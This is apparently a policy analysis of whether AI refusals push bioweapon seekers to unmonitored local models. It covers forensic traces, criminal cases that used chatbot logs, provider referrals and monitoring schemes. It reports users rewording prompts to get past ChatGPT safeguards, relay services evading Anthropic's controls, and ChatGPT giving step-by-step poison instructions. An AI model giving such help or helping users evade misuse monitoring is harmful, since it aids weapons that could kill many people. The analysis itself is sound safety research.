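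Open-weight models may become able to help with known biological weapons before they can help with new ones. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known weapons, but that it didn't reach the company's threshold for helping experts pursue new ones. If so, refusals will stop protecting against known weapons first, while the strongest closed models may still be the only ones that could help an expert make a new one.

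## What traces does a user of an unmonitored model leave?

A weapons seeker who leaves a hosted model for a local one still has to find the model, question it, buy materials and perhaps deal with other people. Most of these steps leave records, although according to premise 5 none of them would reveal him. Moving to a local model changes who holds the records and when anyone reads them. A hosted model's provider can read a dangerous request the day it arrives, possibly months before an attack, whereas the record of a local conversation is on the user's own computer, which police rarely search until they suspect him.

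| Stage | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Search and download | Search history; account and payment details with the provider | Search history; download records on the computer and perhaps at the site that supplied the model |
| Conversation | Usually a copy with the provider, often another on the user's device | A copy on the user's device, if the software keeps one |
| Materials and equipment | Sellers' and banks' records | Same |
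| DNA orders | Screening by the DNA company, if it screens | Same |
| Other people | Messages, witnesses, tips | Same |

Moving to a local model therefore hides little besides the user's conversation. The more likely his other traces are to expose him, the less the authorities lose when he moves. Suppose those traces give the authorities a 30 percent chance of finding him in time, and the provider of a hosted model would have an independent 10 percent chance. If he stays on the hosted model, the chance that at least one of them finds him is 37 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). If he moves, it falls to 30 percent, a drop of seven points rather than the provider's full ten.

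These numbers are made up, and the two chances probably aren't independent. Someone careless enough to type his plan into ChatGPT is also likely to buy equipment under his own name, so a provider would often warn about people someone else would catch anyway. But the provider's warning could come earlier, before he has bought anything.

### Searches and downloads

Someone who runs a local model will probably still use a search engine to find the model and check its answers. Lawyers have long used searches as evidence. One example, from a CNN report carried by KRDO, is a disputed Google search about how long it takes to die in the cold, which featured in the Karen Read murder case. A jury acquitted Read of the most serious charges.

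Downloading a model leaves a record too. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) studied six programs that people use to run or talk to models on a Windows computer. Several kept a download history even after the user deleted the model, sometimes including the web address the file came from. An investigator could use this history to find out whether a suspect had chosen a model with its safeguards removed, and download an identical copy to test how much help it would have given.

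A download is nearly worthless as an early warning. None of the main uses of stripped models that 10a Labs found involved biology, so a site that reported every download would mostly report people with no interest in biology. Even on a suspect's computer, the file proves little by itself. Binalyze's *AI Models*, the documentation for a tool that searches computers for evidence, warns that a model's presence doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

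### What stays on the computer

Jeong and colleagues repeated each action, such as downloading a model, chatting or uploading a file, at least 50 times in each program. They then built a free tool to collect the traces. It recovered everything the user hadn't deleted, including chats with the time of each message and the name of the model that answered. After a deletion, some programs still had copies of chats or uploaded files, while others had nothing the tool could recover.

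Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, ran a similar test on three programs, typing the same ten prompts into each on Windows and Linux and then examining the disk. Depending on the program and how Murtuza used it, the disk held the whole conversation, only the questions, or nothing. As in the Brazilian case, questions without answers don't show how much help the suspect got.

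Both studies tested ordinary use. Murtuza assumes that investigators already have the computer and permission to search it, and that its owner isn't skilled at hiding evidence. A weapons seeker trained to hide evidence might leave much less. Conversations are also harder to recover from phones, and *ORISA*, a study of local-model apps on Android, found no earlier research that would help investigators do it.

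Prosecutors, though, may find a local conversation easier to get than a hosted one. Anthropic soon erases a deleted chat unless its systems have flagged it. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) describes a new guide for investigators on how quickly OpenAI's data expires and which records a customer must switch on before an incident. Chats saved on a user's own computer don't expire on a schedule, so if police seize it a year after the conversation, a user who never deleted them may have left more evidence than a hosted provider still holds.

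Using a hosted model can also leave evidence on the user's device. *LangurTrace* covers programs that connect to a hosted model but store the conversation on the user's machine, along with the key that identifies the account. Police could use that key to ask the provider for any records it has. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) tested how well standard forensic tools extract evidence from OpenAI's desktop program. So even if a provider has agreed to retain nothing, a seized computer may contain the chats.

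None of this gives anyone a reason to seize the computer in the first place.

### When police got the chatbot records

Chatbot histories are now fairly common evidence in American courts. Racovsky's Spanish-language article *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 such cases in two years. Where the order of events is clear, investigators usually had a suspect before they had the chats.

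According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Lidderdale, a man from New Albany, Ohio, sent public officials and others nearly 50 letters containing a white powder, which he sometimes called ricin. He pleaded guilty. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that investigators identified him from the number plate of a car that cameras had filmed dropping off letters at two post offices. A forensic review of his devices showed that he had discussed the threats with an AI chatbot and asked it what charges and sentence he might face.

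Police found him through the car, and the chats then strengthened the case. If he had used a local model, they would still have found him, and a search of his devices might well have turned up the same conversations.

The other case is an alleged arson. Prosecutors say Jonathan Rinderknecht lit a brush fire in Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025, and that it smouldered underground for days before reigniting as the Palisades Fire. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he had asked ChatGPT months earlier for pictures of a city in flames, and cursed at it when it told him the scenes were too violent. According to KRDO, after calling emergency services about the fire, he asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

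The requests for pictures therefore passed through OpenAI's servers months before the fire, but they were hardly grounds for calling the police. Agents first interviewed him on 24 January, after obtaining a search warrant for his apartment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palisades Fire Suspect Lied in Interview, ATF Agent Says* (2026). The affidavit supporting his arrest followed that October, in *USA v. Rinderknecht* (2025). He apparently kept using ChatGPT even when he knew he was under investigation. An agent testified that Rinderknecht asked it how to delete his video messages shortly after agents served a warrant, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026).

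The chats didn't convince the jury, which split ten to two in favour of the defence, and one juror said the logs proved nothing (TechSpot, 2026). The judge declared a mistrial and set a retrial for 19 October 2026 (Insurance Journal, *LA Palisades Fire Jury Fails to Reach Verdict in Arson Trial*, 2026). If the chats looked ambiguous to jurors who knew there had been a fire, they would have looked even more ambiguous to an OpenAI reviewer before it. A biologist's questions would often be harder to interpret than pictures of a burning city.

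Investigators can also use hosted records to connect a known conversation to an unknown person, which they can't do with local records. Gizmodo describes possibly the first American demand of this kind, in which the Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI for data on a user who had told undercover agents about some of their ChatGPT prompts. The prompts were innocuous (one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character), but OpenAI could look up the account behind them. The agents believed they had already identified the suspect from other clues in the conversations, so here too the provider was supplying confirmation. An investigator who found a weapons seeker boasting anonymously about a chatbot's answers could try the same thing, but if the model ran locally, there would be no company to ask.

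### Foreign hosted models

A Chinese company that hosts a model can in principle see every request a user sends, which isn't the case when someone runs a model at home. But the company has little reason to tell a Western police force about those requests, and a Western court would struggle to make it hand over its records. If it reported a user at all, it would presumably be to its own government.

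Anthropic saw some of these users' requests anyway because, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly relayed them to Claude and used the answers to train their own models. Moonshot's requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. Many of the relayed conversations came from people using routing services, which give customers access to many companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. One DeepSeek customer was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and his requests exposed working credentials for a government database.

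A weapons seeker who moved from Claude to Kimi to escape refusals might therefore have ended up talking to Claude. Anthropic's classifiers would have screened his request and perhaps blocked it.

It would be unwise to count on this. Anthropic received the requests from the relay's accounts, so it could identify a customer only if he had typed something revealing. DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools, and an ordinary chat about biology may never have left its servers. Anthropic's examples concern surveillance, software and company documents, not biology. Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons to shut the relays down, and once it closes one, it can no longer see what that relay's customers ask. Publicity may make careful users warier of foreign services, as Islamic State's Khorasan branch already was of DeepSeek, and some may choose local models instead.

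### Purchases and other people

Suppliers and banks have records of what a weapons seeker buys, whichever model he uses. Weapons work and ordinary biological research often need the same materials and technology (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026), so few of the purchases would look alarming on their own. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can connect the purchases, but a supplier that sees only one order usually can't.

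Friends, relatives and neighbours may notice more. In January 2024 someone anonymously told a sheriff's office in Arkansas that Jason Clampit might have poisoned himself and his mother, according to 5NEWS, a local television station. The sheriff's office contacted the FBI, which arrested him after allegedly finding evidence that he was producing ricin. Investigators also obtained text messages in which he discussed making extractions. A tip like this works just as well when the suspect has used only a local model, or no model at all.

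When people work together, more of them know enough to report the plan. Chan and colleagues note that lone actors lack skills and equipment, while organised groups can pool them, so the people who most need help from others also have the most to fear from a tip. This is reassuring about small groups, but much less so about governments.

Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that made biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so they couldn't have reported a weapons plan. A state laboratory also has its own equipment and staff, so its purchases look routine. In such a case, a conversation with a hosted model may be one of the few signs that outsiders see. Anthropic describes a researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the descriptions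 vague. Claude's classifiers let most of the work through, but Anthropic still learned that the programme existed and roughly what it covered. If the researcher had used a local model, Anthropic would have learned nothing, and perhaps no other outsider would have either.

Premise 5 is therefore fairly weak for someone making ricin in a family home and much stronger for a state scientist. But Western police can do least about state scientists, so even a provider that notices one may be able to do little more than warn its own government.

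### DNA orders

Making a virus from a published sequence requires physical DNA, which most people order from a company. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis "a critical control point" because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule that living cells can copy. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences, and they may also check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on which AI model the customer used, if any.

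A suspicious order can raise an alarm before an attack, as a provider's record can. It should also be easier to interpret than a chat, because many students ask about dangerous viruses but very few people have parts of one shipped to their home.

The screening of DNA orders has several gaps. It has often relied on similarity to known hazards, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI tools can now design sequences that do the same job but look very different. On one benchmark, which included a test of getting past such screening, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert. Benchtop machines that make DNA are also spreading, and their owners don't need to place orders, so any check would have to be built into the machine.

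Other weapons seekers don't need synthetic DNA. Ricin comes from a plant, and a scientist may already have the pathogen, as Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher's group probably did. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass checks that stop everybody else.

The law was also patchy at the end of 2025. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework steered federally funded researchers towards companies that screen, but it didn't bind every seller, and in May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace it. Britain's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, which the EU's legislature had yet to pass. Governments may have tightened these rules during 2026. Where screening remains voluntary, a careful company has the same problem as a strict AI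 provider, because a customer it turns away can try a seller that doesn't check.

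## Has detection through a hosted model stopped a biological plot?

There seems to be no public case in which an AI provider's warning led police to someone making a biological weapon. An arrest in Brazil in June 2026 comes closest. The suspect had asked ChatGPT about ricin, and three months later the police still couldn't say what was in four bottles they had found on his property. The lack of a clear success matters because the displacement argument assumes that providers would catch some of the weapons seekers who kept using their models.

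A stopped plot, as the term is used here, has to meet three conditions.

1. Someone was trying to make or obtain a biological, toxin or chemical weapon, and had done more than ask questions.
2. The provider noticed this person's use of its model and alerted the authorities.
3. The authorities intervened because of the alert, before anyone used the weapon.

The case of the Ohio man who sent letters with white powder doesn't show that detection through a hosted model stopped a biological plot, because police found him before they read his chats. A ban alone doesn't show it either, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the banned person was planning anything or whether they stopped.

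This definition makes it hard to credit providers for early warnings. If the police reach a person months before an attack, that person may not have bought or made anything yet, so it is harder to prove that there was a plot.

### A farmer's questions about ricin

The suspect, the farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, had written to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then taking his own life. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), which carries a BBC report, cites investigators who say he also researched toxic substances and reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. The substances included ricin, which brings the case close to biology.

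The cybercrime unit of Brazil's justice ministry passed the case on 16 June to police in the state of Espírito Santo, who arrested the father on the 19th. According to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai* (2026), the police believed he meant to kill the boy on the 20th.

So premises 3 and 4 both held: the provider noticed a dangerous user and reported him, and the police in another country reached him in time. If the investigators are right about the rewording, he also kept trying on the same service after he ran into its safeguards. A refusal can produce this kind of evidence when the user stays.

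It is much less clear whether there was a toxin plot. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, told the BBC that the search had corroborated everything the platform provided. But nobody had identified the substances in the four bottles by mid-September, so the search had not yet confirmed a poison. Nobody had charged the farmer by then either. He left custody on 13 August because the investigation had taken too long. He had to wear an electronic tag and was ordered not to contact his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out, so investigators were searching his phone for signs that he had really approached a gunman, as he told ChatGPT he had.

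If the tests find ricin, this would probably be the first publicly known biological plot stopped by detection through a hosted model. OpenAI may have prevented a murder even if the bottles contain a common farm product, but the case would then have little to do with biology.

The ricin questions alone also seem unlikely to have led to a referral. The farmer named a victim and talked about a hired killer. Police told Jornal Pequeno that he used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, which gives a reviewer far more to go on than a list of questions about poisons. The ministry's cybercrime unit counts this as the third Brazilian case to begin with such an alert, but the published accounts don't connect the other two with biology.

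### Referrals that worked for other crimes

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he recorded her hobbies and the places she often went, and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. He claimed to have bought several firearms, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI's systems detected the conversation, and the company reviewed it and told the FBI. The FBI passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him.

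He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation and two years with an electronic tag. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that he had also been stalking the woman since they separated, phoning her from different numbers, and that the court barred him from contacting her or owning weapons.

This case meets every part of the definition except that the planned weapon was a gun. It may also have been easier to investigate than a biological one, because police could ask the woman about the calls and look at the phone records. If someone has only asked a chatbot about toxins, there may be no victim to interview, and police might have to search his home to learn more.

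Anthropic makes referrals of this kind too. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a 30-year-old who allegedly told Claude twice within a day, in September 2026, that she was going to attack the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company told the police, who charged her with making written threats, a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. According to the sheriff, she told officers that she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic's rules allow it to disclose a user's information without a legal order if it believes an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death.

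The farmer and the two people in Florida all told a chatbot plainly whom they wanted to hurt. Referral therefore seems to work best on people who confide in the model. A careful weapons seeker needs only technical answers and has no reason to confide in it.

### Hundreds of questions and no referrals

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Its sources included current and former employees of the leading AI companies, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onwards.

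ChatGPT answered some of the users' questions with step-by-step instructions. Employees said a high-school biology student could have followed them. Experts on biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", people familiar with the matter told the Journal. OpenAI banned the users and didn't tell the authorities.

OpenAI replied that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it goes to the police when it judges a danger to be credible and real. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

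This argument has some merit. Poisons are much less dangerous to the world than a contagious disease, and a question about a poison may come from a novelist or a worried parent. OpenAI also identified these users and banned them. But nobody can say how many others it missed, and "disrupt" overstates the effect of closing an account after the model has answered.

The episode is the closest thing to a trial of the policy that the displacement argument favours, although OpenAI didn't intend it as one. According to The Decoder's summary, executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. So for a while OpenAI ran a service that answered a fair number of dangerous questions and could see who was asking them. Premise 3 held for the users OpenAI detected, but premise 4 failed for all of them, and some got help that experts considered accurate.

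Perhaps none of the users deserved a referral. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that other companies have received similar questions, and that it is unclear whether these came from malicious people or from people testing the systems. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell. Alexe, a postgraduate student of intelligence and security, posed as a crime writer and asked the chatbot DeepAI about ways of spreading a virus. It supplied general biology that matched the published literature. A reviewer who read only that conversation would have seen a stranger asking about an attack and giving a thin excuse.

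If 300 people asked and three were serious, referring all 300 would have sent police to 297 innocent people, and some of those visits would have gone badly. Referring nobody left the three at large, and it meant no one found out how many were serious. OpenAI would need that number to decide how readily to refer the next group. It has loosened its referral rules since the summer of 2025, so it might refer a few of the same people today.

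CybersecAsia notes that American law didn't require OpenAI to do any of this. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological ones, to the authorities within seven days. The most serious would have to reach congressional leaders within 48 hours. As described, the bill mainly covers what models can do and how they fail, so it might have required OpenAI to disclose that ChatGPT was giving accurate answers about poisons, but not to name anyone who had asked.

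### What Anthropic found and whom it banned

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 gives the most detailed public account of a provider monitoring biological work. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, published the same day, goes further than Anthropic and describes the work as possible biological weapons development. In two of the report's five cases, the virology platform and the influenza researcher, refusals changed which model did the work, while in the other three Claude mostly helped.

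The third case involved orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. In about an hour, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses. The proposed research would examine how these viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers let the application through because it focused on weakening the viruses. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to evade the immune system.

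The account behind this request belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It logged in through the same servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. A reviewer who read the account's messages as one person's would have been badly confused.

In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins from several kinds of animal, and then a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. The fifth researcher is the one who redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the progress reports vague.

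Anthropic says its classifiers mostly didn't interfere with the last two researchers, by design. The classifiers are meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, whereas these scientists were working on new compounds that could become drugs or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the good uses of such work while blocking the bad ones, because it can't reliably detect the user's intent.

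None of these cases is a stopped plot. There is no proof of a weapon, and Anthropic reports no arrest. Anthropic says it told government authorities about the virology platform but doesn't say it did so in the other cases. It says it banned the fourth and fifth researchers because they were using Claude from countries where it isn't offered. It is unclear what rule they would have broken, or whether anyone would have stopped them, if they had worked in a country Anthropic serves.

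In a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, some of which had notable potential for both good and harm. The search is evidence for premise 3, because it shows that a provider can find state-linked biology when it looks for it. It is weaker evidence that a provider can find individuals, because searching for known institutions is far easier than searching for one person with no affiliation. A sweep like this would miss a weapons seeker working alone.

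Anthropic doesn't claim to have averted an attack. It sees the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely get around its controls to do research with possible military uses, but says the cases don't show that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

### How the police found three ricin plots

Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the product was very impure. Three recent plots show where the first warning tends to come from.

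In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had made a small amount of ricin in his flat. The first tip came from a foreign intelligence service, reportedly the CIA, which had noticed him buying an unusual quantity of the raw material online. A German court sentenced him to ten years in prison. AI played no part, since chatbots that could have helped him didn't exist yet.

In January 2023 police in Castrop-Rauxel, a town in western Germany, arrested two Iranian brothers on suspicion of planning an Islamist attack with ricin and cyanide. The tip again came from abroad, reportedly from the FBI. The searches found neither poison, but a court later convicted one of the brothers. ChatGPT had been available for about five weeks, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they used it.

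The third plot did involve a chatbot. In November 2025 the Anti-Terrorism Squad in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two younger accomplices. According to an assessment by the company Indago Technologies, which Alexe summarises, the doctor had allegedly turned his flat into a makeshift laboratory and was taking direction from a handler in Islamic State's Khorasan branch. He had used ordinary search engines and at least one publicly available AI chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers. Investigators concluded that he hadn't yet isolated any ricin.

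The police reportedly acted on a tip about the doctor's extremist activity, and they haven't made its source public. Nothing suggests that it came from an AI company. Alexe doesn't name the chatbot, so we can't tell whether its provider flagged the questions, flagged and dismissed them, or kept no records. Some months earlier, the Khorasan branch's own technology bulletin had recommended a privacy-focused assistant for highly sensitive questions, and the doctor may have followed that advice. Even on a monitored service, a doctor asking about chemicals and where to buy them would look fairly ordinary.

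In both German cases, an intelligence service seems to have noticed a purchase or an online contact, which would have been visible whatever software the suspect used at home. That counts against premise 5, because moving to a local model wouldn't have hidden these men. But the evidence is lopsided, because the police discovered all three plots. Someone whose only mistake was asking a hosted model questions wouldn't appear in a list like this unless a provider had reported him.

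Intelligence services can also connect a purchase with the buyer's extremist contacts, which providers can't do. OpenAI can see the questions and perhaps an email address. To do what the foreign services did for Germany, a provider would have to pass weak signals to someone who has the other information, but its referral rules mostly require it to wait for a strong signal.

### Why the missing success is weak evidence

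There is no public case of a provider's monitoring stopping a biological plot. This is only slight evidence that monitoring doesn't work, because there have been so few plots to stop.

Forty ricin cases in nearly fifty years is a little under one a year. This estimate assumes there have been four since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that the people behind half of them asked a hosted model something revealing. A good monitoring system that notices half of those people and refers half of the ones it notices would have stopped half a plot on average by now (4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), with about a 61 percent chance of having stopped none. A poor system that notices a tenth and refers a tenth of those would have stopped 0.02 plots on average, with a 98 percent chance of having stopped none. If no plot has been stopped, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance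 that the system is poor at about 62 percent. With twice as many plots and still none stopped, that would rise to about 72 percent.

The shares are made up, and the count covers only recorded ricin plots. But with any plausible numbers, four years is too short to show much, because even excellent monitoring could easily have stopped no plots in that time.

The ChatGPT episode is better evidence because it bears directly on whether a provider that notices a weapons seeker will tell anyone. If four of the hundreds of users were serious and OpenAI had an even chance of referring each of them, the chance that it would refer nobody was one in sixteen. If none of the users was serious, referring nobody was the right decision.

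Successes may also be secret, because police sometimes protect the source of a tip. For ordinary crimes, though, the secrecy doesn't seem to last. Brazilian newspapers reported OpenAI's part in the farmer's arrest within about a week. The Florida analyst wrote his messages in March, and the story had spread to Korea by August. Companies criticised for doing too little also have a strong reason to publicise a foiled poisoning. So if a provider's alert had led to an arrest before the spring of 2026, that would probably be public by now. Governments, however, could keep a warning about a state programme secret for decades.

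The largest gap in the evidence may be the bans that worked. If a user who was half-serious about a poison lost his account and gave up out of fear, these records would not show it, and the provider would never know it had stopped him. The bans whose aftermath is public did not keep users out. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account, and the virology platform's operator was back within days. These cases may be unrepresentative, because a ban that works usually leaves nothing to report.

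Providers could find out more without much effort. They could publish how many of their referrals concern biology and what the police found in each case. They could also ask researchers to follow up with a sample of banned users, though that would mean contacting people who may have done nothing wrong.

### What providers learn without an arrest

Keeping dangerous users on a hosted model could be worthwhile even if it never leads to an arrest, because the provider can study what they ask and how the model answers. OpenAI's staff kept finding dangerous answers from GPT-5 after its release, according to The Decoder, and outside experts could then judge how accurate such answers were. A benchmark can't fully replace these real conversations, since it tests only questions that researchers thought of. Nobody can collect such conversations from people running local models at home.

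Detection is useful only if the company acts on what it finds. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. The Journal reported that the company lowered the rating that autumn, despite what its staff kept finding. Anthropic says it used its five cases to improve its safeguards, and it concluded from them that the safe way to offer the strongest biology skills is through trusted access.

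For governments, detection through hosted models is useful mostly for what it reveals about state programmes. Western officials learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from defectors such as Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992. The toxin researcher who wrote quarterly reports with Claude revealed a small part of what governments once needed a defector to learn. Anthropic argues that providers will keep acquiring threat information that governments lack, and that having it early leaves time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, police action.

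Anthropic got this information partly because Claude was helping. The third customer got a finished grant application, and the fifth researcher had help with the reports and probably with some of the science. Giving such help to get information might be acceptable when the work is ambiguous and the scientist could have done it anyway, but it would be much harder to justify if the user were a novice asking for the one thing he couldn't work out alone.

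Such information may also become scarcer. Anthropic published its cases without names, but any state scientist who reads them will learn that the company studies conversations and reports some to governments. A state that objects to this could order its laboratories to use a domestic model, and the most secretive programmes have probably done so already.

Alexe suggests a way for companies to track trends without reading everybody's chats. A provider would log events under pseudonyms, such as a cluster of questions about toxins in one session, and set clear thresholds for when staff may look more closely. Companies could then compare patterns through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that already coordinates responses to extremist material. This would help show whether interest in toxins is growing and whether the same tricks appear on several services. It would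 identify a weapons seeker only if someone crossed a threshold and a reviewer opened the conversation. The provider would then face the same decision about referral that OpenAI faced with its hundreds of users.

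## When would answering and watching be safer than refusing?

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for relying on detection because refusals are weak. Users can often talk a model out of refusing, and ten years of research on the problem had made only slow progress. But someone seeking a weapon probably has to ask a great many questions, and the provider needs to recognise only one of them to detect the attempt.

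Suppose an attack takes 100 requests, and the provider has a 5 percent chance of catching each. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so the provider has about a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one. Monitoring that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous requests would therefore still expose nearly every such attacker. Greenblatt assumes that staff have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1 percent of all requests.

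Greenblatt proposes combining refusals with monitoring. The provider would remove biology from its ordinary model's training data and sell access to a second model that knows the subject. Customers would have to submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. The provider would still train the second model to refuse questions about bioterrorism. Several monitoring programs would check each exchange, and biologists would read the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone they caught and report them to the FBI. Before relying on the system, the provider would have biologists and AI experts try about 50 dangerous requests to confirm that the monitoring was very likely to catch them.

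Detection in this plan is a backup for when refusals fail. Refusing less in order to detect more is a different policy, although its supporters could use the same arithmetic.

### What the 99.4 percent depends on

The chance of catching a weapons seeker depends heavily on how many requests they make. It falls to 79 percent with 30 requests and 40 percent with ten. Greenblatt assumes that a weapons seeker needs at least hundreds, and concedes in a footnote that the case would be different if between one and 30 very good answers were enough, but thinks that kind of help probably wouldn't matter much. A commenter on the post worries that if models outperform human experts, a few answers might provide much of the help needed, and governments would have a reason to attack the safeguards.

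Models can also now work for hours on a single instruction. A monitor can check each step, so the provider still has many chances to notice misuse, but the user may have most of the help before a person reviews the work.

The calculation is also correct only if each request gives monitors an independent chance to catch the person. A weapons seeker with a convincing cover story will probably use it every time. If one in five has a story that monitors never see through, the overall chance of catching a weapons seeker drops to about 80 percent (0.8 × 0.994), and further questions from those people don't raise it.

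Catching a user eventually may also be too late. If each request has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the first catch comes on average at the 20th request, after 19 answers, and the reviewer may not read it that day. Greenblatt suggests suspending users who have many requests waiting for review.

Even a 0.6 percent failure rate is worrying if many people are trying to build biological weapons. Among 200 such people, about one would be expected to get through, and the chance that at least one would is about 70 percent. Greenblatt proposes that the provider be required to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people using the model to build these weapons.

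Identity also matters, because banned users of ordinary chatbots, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker, have opened new accounts. Greenblatt wants passport checks partly to make it harder to open a second account and partly so that the authorities can prosecute.

The 99.4 percent is only the chance that the provider notices a weapons seeker. If the provider reported half the people it noticed, and the police stopped half of those reported in time, the chance of stopping a weapons seeker would be about 25 percent (0.994 × 0.5 × 0.5). OpenAI reported none of the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons.

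Greenblatt concedes that the approach does nothing about misuse of open-weight models. He would rather developers didn't publish the weights of models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until the world has strong defences. He wrote the post when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best hosted one in general ability, so a weapons seeker who doesn't want to prove their identity can use an open-weight model instead.

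### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show when watching would be safer than refusing. It compares an average weapons seeker's chance of success when a provider refuses strictly with the chance when a provider answers more freely and relies on detection. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share using unmonitored models if the provider refuses | 60% |
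| k | Share using unmonitored models if the provider answers and watches | 30% |
| L | Chance of success with an unmonitored model | 2% |
| R | Chance of success with a hosted model that refuses | 1% |
| H | Chance of success with a hosted model that answers | 4% |
| r | Chance that detection stops a user who stays, if the provider refuses | 10% |
| w | Chance that detection stops a user who stays, if the provider answers and watches | 30% |

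Under refusal, the risk per weapons seeker is m·L + (1 − m)·R·(1 − r). People who use unmonitored models contribute 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, and those who stay contribute 0.4 × 1% × 0.9 = 0.36%, for a total of 1.56%.

If the provider answers and watches, the risk is k·L + (1 − k)·H·(1 − w). People on unmonitored models contribute 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%, and those who stay contribute 0.7 × 4% × 0.7 = 1.96%. The total is 2.56%, so with these numbers watching leads to about two thirds more successful attacks than refusing.

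To find how good detection would have to be, set the second total equal to 1.56 percent and solve for w:

0.6% + 2.8% × (1 − w) = 1.56%

1 − w = 0.96 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.34

w ≈ 66%

Answering and watching is therefore as safe as refusing only if detection stops about two in three of the weapons seekers who stay. If the answering model helps less, so that H is 2 percent, the equation becomes 0.6% + 1.4% × (1 − w) = 1.56%, and detection needs to stop only about 31 percent of them.

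An example with 100 weapons seekers shows why answering and watching does badly. Thirty use unmonitored models under either policy. Another 30 would leave over refusals but stay if the provider answered. These are the people the displacement argument is about, and keeping them raises their chance of success from 2 percent to 2.8 percent, because the extra help outweighs the extra risk of being stopped. The other 40 would stay even if refused, and answering them raises their chance from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. Supporters of watching tend to overlook this last group.

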